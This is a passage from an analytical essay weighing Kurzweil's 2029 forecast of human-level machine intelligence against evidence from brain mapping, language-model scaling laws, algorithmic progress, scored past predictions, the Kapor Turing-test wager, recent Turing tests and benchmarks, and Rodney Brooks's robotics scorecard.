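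Their sample probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. They chose series for which someone had kept records, then dropped the technologies whose full record showed no clear improvement, such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. This matters little for computing, which was obviously improving long before 2005. It would matter much more for anyone who applied these error bands to progress in software or brain science, since all 53 series track the cost of things people already knew how to make.

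## Whether more computing has supplied the missing software

The fastest supercomputers have matched Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the human brain's computing capacity since 2013. His case for 2029 therefore depends on the software. He named two ways of getting it, reverse-engineering the brain and training networks on text, which have progressed at very different speeds.

### How far brain mapping has got

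Reverse-engineering a brain starts with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The largest complete connectome, from a male fruit fly, has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the decade-long collaboration that produced it. The team announced the map in October 2025, eleven months before the journal article, in HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025).

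Kurzweil expected complete, detailed maps of the human brain in the 2020s. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly map, so reaching it would take 19 more doublings. The first complete map, of a worm with 300 neurons, appeared in 1986, and the record has doubled about every 4.3 years since. At that rate, a human map would arrive around 2106. Progress has been faster since 2020, when the record was a map of half a fly brain with 25,000 neurons. The growth since then implies a doubling about every two years and a human map in the early 2060s. Even if the record doubled every year, the rate at which Kurzweil thought data about the brain was growing, a human map would not arrive until 2044.

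These extrapolations rest on only a few maps, so the dates are very rough, but none is close to the 2020s. Researchers have mapped only small samples of larger brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the maps and simulations available for five species.

| Animal | Most complete wiring map | What simulations reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, with about ten maps from different individuals | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
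| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, with human checking under way | Some eye movements, and swimming that follows a moving scene |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Networks of simplified neurons near human scale, run as tests of feasibility |

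The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, fewer than the fly has, but its 523 million connections are over four times as many as the fly's. Software detected those connections, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

Kurzweil also underestimated how fine the scans would have to be. In 2001 he described a plan to scan a mouse brain at a resolution of just under 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which he thought was very close to what reverse engineering needs. Zanichelli and colleagues base their storage estimates on 10 nanometres, which is about twenty times finer in each of three dimensions and so produces about 8,000 times as much data. A scan of a mouse brain at that resolution would take up about a billion gigabytes.

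The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030, which would bring a human map within a budget of $100 billion. But costs have so far halved only about every five years, and going from $100 to $1 in five years would require them to halve every nine months.

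A jump of that kind isn't absurd, because most of the money has gone on correcting software's mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI has cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around half a billion dollars. Kurzweil predicted this kind of feedback, in which better computing speeds up brain science, but it has come too late for his schedule.

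### From a wiring map to a working model

Kurzweil also expected scientists to understand brains soon after scanning them. The worm is the best test of this, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years. One recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawling and some of its responses to its surroundings. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic movement, but not yet how real worms follow chemical trails, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

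An experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe helps explain why this is taking so long. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording how others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside their direct connections. For the worm, this confirms Allen and Greaves's argument that a diagram of the parts would not be enough without knowing how the parts work together.

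The fly gives Kurzweil more support. Models based on its connectome have successfully predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. Januszewski and Jain also describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of its hindbrain with other evidence. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Kurzweil had this kind of region-by-region work in mind, although the study covers only one circuit.

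Measurements of brain activity have improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has risen about 100-fold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Doubling every year would have raised it 131,000-fold. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, even in the worm. In mice the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

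Faster computers would not do much to solve these problems. Simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single AI chip can perform. It also takes one to two terabytes of memory, which requires several chips, but any well-funded laboratory can afford them. But researchers lack the measurements they need to decide what to simulate. They don't know which biological details matter, and they rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal.

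Kurzweil's timetable for this route was wrong by decades. According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves judged all three routes to the software unlikely to succeed by 2045, and so far they look right about brain science. Their explanation, a complexity brake, is harder to confirm because few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress could be due to the brake, to a lack of money and staff, or to both. Brain mapping has also advanced more steadily than Allen and Greaves's account of irregular discoveries suggests.

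### How a language model learns what nobody programmed

The 2001 essay gave one paragraph to training networks on text, and that route has produced far more. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

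loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Developers don't program a language model to add, but its training text contains sums. To predict what follows "347 + 512 =" when that sum never appeared in training, the network needs some internal procedure that adds correctly. Parameter changes that move it towards such a procedure reduce its prediction error, so they are kept during training. The same process can produce the ability to translate, because some documents contain the same passage in two languages, and to program, because the web contains a lot of code. Developers then train the model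 further on instructions, human ratings and problems with checkable answers.

Engineers choose the network's structure, the data and the measure of error, and the training program sets the network's weights. This avoids the problem that defeated MYCIN's hand-written rules.

### What a scaling law predicts

Loss falls very regularly as networks and datasets grow. Researchers call the formula that describes this a scaling law. The DeepMind researchers whose 2022 results affected Cotra's forecast fitted this one:

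L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the network trains on more text.

A network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about one in seven each time. Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81, equivalent to a probability of about one in six.

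The constants depend on the data and on how developers divide text into tokens. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the loss above the floor fell as compute to the power −0.093. With that exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute, compared with 90 times for DeepMind's exponent of −0.154. A forecaster can extrapolate either curve, but only after measuring it for a particular setup.

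A lower loss also doesn't show which ability the model has gained. Suppose that only a hundred tokens in a million are answers to difficult sums. If the model goes from giving those answers a probability of one in a thousand to getting them all right, it has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0007. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount. The hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.12, enough for well over a hundred changes of that size, and the formula cannot predict which ones will occur.

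Developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Kurzweil could forecast how much computing would be available, but not what it would make possible. Scaling laws also let forecasters predict a model's loss, but forecasters still need separate evidence to connect a given loss to human-level ability.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

If more computing were enough by itself, the methods of 2012 would work as well as newer ones on the computers of 2023. Researchers measure the contribution of better methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same loss, the new method's gain is tenfold.

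Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of language models in 2024 and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Because the two effects multiply, their shares can be compared by counting powers of ten. By that measure, algorithms supplied about 38% of the growth in effective compute, and hardware and spending supplied the rest. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later argument that the estimate for algorithms may be about ten times too high, which would reduce the algorithms' share to about 32%.

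Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They replaced or removed the improvements in a small modern network one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate effects, including the change to a new type of network, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the improvements overlapped and together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements the team didn't test brought the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

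The explanation they propose is that the most important improvements help large networks more than small ones. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, which have largely replaced them, can refer directly to any earlier token in the passage. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as transformers for the same loss. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, they needed 29 times as much. Extended to 2023 budgets, their results give a total gain of 3,360-fold:

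| Improvement | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The arithmetic explains how a single invention can look like continuous progress. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, and b is larger than a, the new method can match the old method's performance with compute proportional to C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as:

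f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as compute budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency gain of a modern transformer over an LSTM grew by 63% a year. The gain therefore scales with compute to the power of about 0.35. The same series of models shows no growth in algorithmic efficiency when measured against an ordinary transformer. Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would thus show rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented a new algorithm since 2017.

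These results come from small networks, with under 30 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond them. The two largest improvements still accounted for most of the gain when the team changed the measured difference between the exponents by 25%. The experiments also include no innovations after 2023 and leave out reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to another tenfold increase in training compute, though they cost more to run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that companies may keep some improvements secret, in which case published research would understate progress at the leading laboratories.

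### What happens to algorithms when compute slows

Forecasters often treat compute and algorithms as two separate trends and multiply them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows what this assumes. It plots a model's capability against the logarithm of its training compute, which gives a straight line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

If better algorithms raise b, developers at every scale gain the same amount, but if they raise the slope, k, developers with more compute gain more. The paper's main estimate assumes that all progress comes through b, but its appendix also covers changes in k.

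The difference matters for forecasts that expect spending to slow. With an exponent of 0.35, if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the change to transformers yields a further 1.6-fold gain each year, for 6.7-fold growth in total. If compute growth dropped to twofold, that gain would drop to 1.3-fold and the total to about 2.5-fold. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, less compute already means fewer experiments and slower discovery. Here, less compute also reduces the benefit of discoveries already made.

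*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. AI systems that took over research could then invent much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips. That would favour the later dates over forecasts like Kokotajlo's, in which automated research sharply speeds up progress. The evidence so far shows that past gains depended on scale, but it doesn't establish that future gains must.

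Scale-dependent gains also support Kurzweil's argument in one respect. If a new method shows its advantage only on large networks, researchers with small computers may test it and wrongly reject it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute can prevent the discovery of such methods as well as reduce their benefits. This is a better reason to expect software to follow hardware than Kurzweil's production-planning example, because it explains how more computing can help people find new methods.

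### Whether building intelligence requires understanding it

Brain emulation and language models test different parts of Allen and Greaves's claim that the software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

Researchers have complete maps of the worm's wiring but still can't reproduce much of its behaviour. This suggests that copying a brain requires some understanding of it, which counts against Cannon's argument that scanning can replace understanding.

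Training a network requires a different kind of knowledge: how to calculate the parameter changes, keep training stable and divide compute between network size and data. Engineers have made progress even when some of this knowledge was wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that recommended too little data for large networks, partly because they had based it on small ones. DeepMind's researchers corrected it two years later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that anyone who followed the earlier law at 2023 scale would have used 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. At the rate compute was growing, that is about eleven months of progress.

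A better understanding of training saves time and money, but engineers can make large advances without it. It is uncertain whether they can reach human-level intelligence without that understanding.

### How much credit Kurzweil's argument earns

A defender of Kurzweil can say that he was right about the trend and that the particular method mattered little, because enough cheap computing lets researchers try many approaches until one works. To support this, the defender would need evidence that other methods would have reached similar abilities with somewhat more compute or time.

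The LSTM experiments provide some evidence that more computing can make up for a missing algorithm. If LSTMs needed 352 times as much compute as early transformers in 2023, then at the rate compute budgets were growing, a field that had never found transformers would have been only about four years behind. The delay would have grown by about four months with each further year, but the older method would still have improved. This estimate probably understates the delay, because LSTMs process tokens in sequence and so their training can't be spread across many chips as easily. The evidence would be stronger if a quite different method, such as LeCun's world models, reached comparable abilities with comparable compute.

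A critic could argue that Kurzweil was lucky. He considered reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling route, and it has barely begun to produce results. Most of the measured improvement in language-model algorithms came from a single design change in 2017, which no hardware trend predicted. The web also happened to contain trillions of words that people had written for other purposes. To show that this was luck, the critic needs evidence that the breakthrough could easily have come decades later, or that nothing else would have worked without it. The LSTM results imply only a modest delay, which counts against the claim of luck, at least for the abilities that language models already have.

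Kurzweil deserves credit for his paragraph on training networks to read and for his general expectation that cheap computing would make learning methods work. But he didn't derive the 2029 date from either.

No one has yet built a human-level machine, so Allen and Greaves may still be right that engineers must first understand human intelligence. Success at writing and programming doesn't show that the same methods will supply every other ability. But to support the claim, their defenders need to identify an ability that doesn't improve with larger networks, better data and new training methods, and that engineers can supply only after scientists explain how it works in people.

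Lasting memory is the best remaining example for the argument that engineers must first understand the brain, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing it. The argument will lose that example if engineers solve the problem with something like Sutton's continual backprop, without first explaining human memory. If they keep failing until neuroscientists work out how brains store new experience without erasing the old, Allen and Greaves will have been right about the most important part, and the slow progress of brain science will directly affect when human-level machine intelligence arrives.

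## How past forecasts of both kinds have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast about human-level machine intelligence, but Kurzweil and his critics have both made smaller predictions whose dates have passed. Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. People have scored his predictions for 2009 and 2019, with very different results.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

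In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his 147 predictions for 2009 himself. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. In an earlier count of 108 predictions, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum, they made up 94%.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted a score that didn't depend on one person's judgement. He split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, mostly through online forums, to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones, and together they made 531 assessments.

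The instructions were lenient about timing, since a prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. But volunteers had to read words such as "many" and "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, could choose which statements to rate. Armstrong published the instructions and both groups' results in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

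| Who judged the 2009 predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Kurzweil's leniency about near misses can't explain the whole gap between his rating of his predictions and the volunteers' rating. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the nine volunteers rated predictions outright false in 32% of their assessments. Counting all the other assessments as correct, including "weakly false" and "cannot decide", would still give Kurzweil only 68%. He and the volunteers must have disagreed about what many of the predictions meant, or about whether they had happened.

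Some of the disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried music players in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins. He also counts as true his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because cameras and music players contain computers. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and a commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that he was counting each processor core as a separate computer.

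Timing explains some of the rest. Kurzweil says his predictions were for decades, not years, so he counts some as essentially correct even though they were still a few years from coming true. The volunteers may also have made mistakes. By Kurzweil's account, phone apps that translated speech came out during 2009, and a volunteer could easily have missed them.

The score also depends on how the predictions are divided. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list has this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Splitting raised Kurzweil's score there, but it lowers his score when one mistake makes several later statements false. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be roughly right put his success rate at 10–20%.

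The volunteers' score is more useful for judging Kurzweil's forecasts because Armstrong told them that a prediction should have helped someone in 1999 make better decisions. By that standard, customers carrying iPods in their pockets don't fulfil the forecast of computerised clothing, since a tailor who had prepared for it would have gained nothing from them. Kurzweil isn't the only futurist to mark himself generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another rates 66% of his own forecasts correct and a further 22% essentially correct.

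We can't judge Kurzweil's skill even from the volunteers' score, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same predictions. Some were fairly safe, such as China becoming a powerful economic player. Many also depend on computers getting cheaper, so they tend to come true or fail together. Armstrong and colleagues still find 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. They recommend paying more attention to his model of computing trends than to his personal judgement, since his self-assessment suggests he learns little from feedback.

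### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, his call for volunteers, one volunteer asked what Kurzweil could have meant by a statement on employment. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The share rated true or weakly true fell to 24%, from 42% in the earlier exercise.

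Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality did particularly badly. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller might seem to be in the room, and artificial touch to be "fully convincing" and widely available. The volunteers who rated his forecasts agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false.

Two of Kurzweil's false predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance, came true within months because of the pandemic in 2020. The technology had been ready for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. Many of his predictions depend on what people choose to use as well as what is possible. His 2029 claim is only about what a machine can do, so mistakes about people's preferences shouldn't count heavily against it.

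One reader suggested that Kurzweil might correctly predict what will happen but expect it to take half as long as it does. His thirty-year forecast of human-level intelligence would then come true in 2059. If his predicted dates are instead consistently about ten years too early, it would come true in 2039. The reader gave the first idea a 25% chance and the second 15%. Armstrong doubted that the errors would follow any such rule.

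The type of prediction probably matters more. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, another reader of the 2019 list thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Carbon nanotubes hadn't replaced silicon in chips, for example, but neural networks were in wide use. Live captions and conversation translation had also arrived, though only in the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time. This is one reader's impression, but it is relevant because the 2029 forecast is mostly about software. Kurzweil also correctly predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997.

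### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

One version of Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has written scoring rules. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Its account of the dispute, *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

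*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates by text: one computer and three people the judges don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, so a judge spends eight hours asking questions. Candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

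Kurzweil wins his bet with Kapor if any computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029. A three-member committee chooses the judges and settles the remaining details. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint a representative, and they choose the third member together if they can agree.

Even a machine that imitated a human perfectly could fail the ranking test, as could a real person in its place. If the judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart and ranked them at random without ties, the machine would finish in the top two, and so pass, only half the time. Ties raise its chances somewhat. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer must pass. On the other hand, Kurzweil can request extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, and a single success would be enough.

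Kapor argues in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that to pass the Turing test, a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil has kept to a demanding version of the test even when an easier one would have suited him. In 2014, he rejected claims that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, and published his own conversation with it. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he didn't think fifteen minutes was long enough for the test.

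Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win this bet. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that a machine would pass under the bet's rules.

### What recent Turing tests have found

The best-known recent results come from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In their 2025 tests, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges did worse than chance.

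In Jones and Bergen's earlier study, each judge talked to only one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges decided that the best version of GPT-4 was human in 49.7% of games and that real people were human in 66%. The 2025 result of 73% shows that GPT-4.5 is more convincing than a typical person, because judges compared the two directly. Comparing that 73% with the earlier 66% would not show this, because the studies used different designs.

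We can use these figures for a rough estimate of the wager's first test. If each judge independently has a probability p of mistaking the machine for a person, the chance that at least two of three do so is:

3p² − 2p³

This gives 82% when p is 73%, and 50% when p is 50%. But the wager's judges have two hours with each candidate, instead of five minutes with two, and much more reason to prepare. They may also call all four candidates human, or none of them. The real value of p could therefore be quite different.

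*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) provides some evidence on whether longer conversations make machines easier to detect. It asked people to tell real online discussions from ones written by language models. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify, though success seemed to rise with length up to a point and then fall. But these participants read finished discussions, whereas a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer and look for contradictions.

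Judges don't seem to be much harder to fool in other languages. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the researchers' preregistered criterion, but with so few games, the test couldn't have ruled out the possibility that judges would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run.

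The imitation also leaves traces that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of dialogues and picked the one in which both speakers were human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A judge who learned to spot these traces might do much better than the students and members of the public who usually take part in such studies. The wager lets the committee choose expert judges, so Kapor's side has good reason to ask for them.

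Speech is harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk, and people correctly classified 73% of all dialogues and 84% of those that included a machine. This doesn't affect the wager, which uses only text, but it matters for a standard that covers everything an educated person can do with their mind.

### Passing the test and doing any cognitive task

In a 2005 passage quoted by AI Impacts, Kurzweil wrote that passing the Turing test would indicate intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In 2024, he gave Marcus a standard broader than the Turing test, under which a machine must be able to do any cognitive task an educated human can.

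Jones and Bergen's results show that a short test can't replace the broader standard. *Who are you?* points out that success depends strongly on the instructions given to the model. Telling a model to adopt a persona changes its manner without teaching it to do anything new. GPT-5, a later and more capable model, scored only 57% on the AGI scale. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues that the classical test covers only a small part of conversation, and conversation is only one of the things educated people do.

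A two-hour test is more informative than a shorter one because a judge can set problems, teach the candidate something and come back to it later. But two hours of text can't show whether a machine could learn a job over six months. A capable machine could also fail because judges recognised its writing style, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

A single counterexample would refute Kurzweil's forecast under the broader standard, but confirming it would require testing machines on a list of tasks that critics accept as complete. People would also have to agree on which educated human to compare the machines with, since nobody can do every task that some educated person can.

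Forecasters seem to expect a gap between winning the bet and meeting the broader standard. The copy of the Metaculus page that gave the wager an 85% chance also listed a question about whether AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Forecasters gave that a 12% chance of happening before 2030. Few educated people could do it either, but the forecasts show much less confidence in AI's ability to handle long, practical tasks than in its ability to hold a conversation.

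### How the critics' predictions have fared

Critics have put dates on their claims less often than Kurzweil has. Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research is one of the oldest critiques that can be checked. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing, for the right reasons, how much trouble ambiguity would give computers. But he also wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. He underestimated how much progress was possible with digital computers, which have since surpassed every human at chess, translated most texts understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which relies on wordplay.

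Marcus has been more willing to name tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a bet Marcus offered Elon Musk about what AI would still fail to do in 2029. Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Musk didn't respond. One task was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify. Another was to write software without merely joining together code from existing libraries.

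The mathematical task now looks like a poor choice for Marcus. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI agents had recently found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that formal proof checkers had confirmed them. Converting *any* published proof is a broader task, so these results don't settle the question. But the remaining difficulty looks much smaller than it did in 2022, and there are three years left.

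### Tests built to be hard for machines

Researchers who think machines lack some ability often build a test for it. ARC-AGI is a series of tests that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to discover the goal. FrontierMath instead uses problems that are hard even for mathematicians, with the hardest in Tier 4.

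| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Just over 5 months |

The FrontierMath comparison isn't exact. The 5% score is for the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and the 97.6% score is for a revised set of 43. Epoch AI, which runs the test, published the corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting an answer key can raise a score, because right answers may previously have counted as wrong, but it can't plausibly account for a rise this large. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared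 the tier saturated.

The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information it receives. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which allows a fair comparison with other models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference suggests that keeping track of earlier steps was much of the remaining difficulty. Better software around a model can apparently make up for some of its weaknesses within a single game, but this is little evidence about learning that lasts for months.

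These scores are evidence against predictions that such abilities would take decades, but a test's designers haven't necessarily made that prediction. Surveys of experts' forecasts are a better check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The median expert in its surveys doesn't expect AGI until 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. Experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be underestimating progress towards AGI, but this doesn't follow if benchmarks leave out the abilities that will take longest to develop.

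Individual forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In a survey, Cotra predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and she reports in Planned Obsolescence that nearly all her predictions were too high. She also expected the combined annualised revenue of leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She suspects the survey's starting revenue figure was too low, which would make her error smaller.

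### What has stayed hard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

| Ability | Brooks's 2018 date | What he found in January 2026 |
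|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress, although suction grippers had improved |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No suitable robot that could handle clutter and a single step |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks only |
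| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025 | No demonstration |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Fluent conversation, but no lasting memory that it could update |

Most of Brooks's dates are the earliest he thought possible, so only an earlier arrival could prove them wrong. A parcel robot that arrived in 2060 would still satisfy "no earlier than 2025". The predictions are useful evidence against people who expected rapid progress in robotics, but they don't show that Brooks can predict when that progress will come.

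Kurzweil grades himself generously at least once. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, even though by his own explanation they are very large deep-learning networks. He was right that something important would appear and that researchers had already published the central idea, but the advance came from deep learning, the approach he expected it to replace.

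Four of the five abilities in the table are physical, while Kurzweil's standard covers only cognitive tasks. Slow progress on the physical abilities is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, but stronger evidence against forecasts that machines will soon do all work. Brooks expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

The conversational agent is more relevant to Kurzweil's forecast. Brooks thinks it needs a way to remember past events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself. These are much the same missing abilities as the memory storage that scored zero on the AGI scale and the continual learning that Patel and Sutton consider essential. Even Brooks, a well-known sceptic, underestimated how long they would take to develop.

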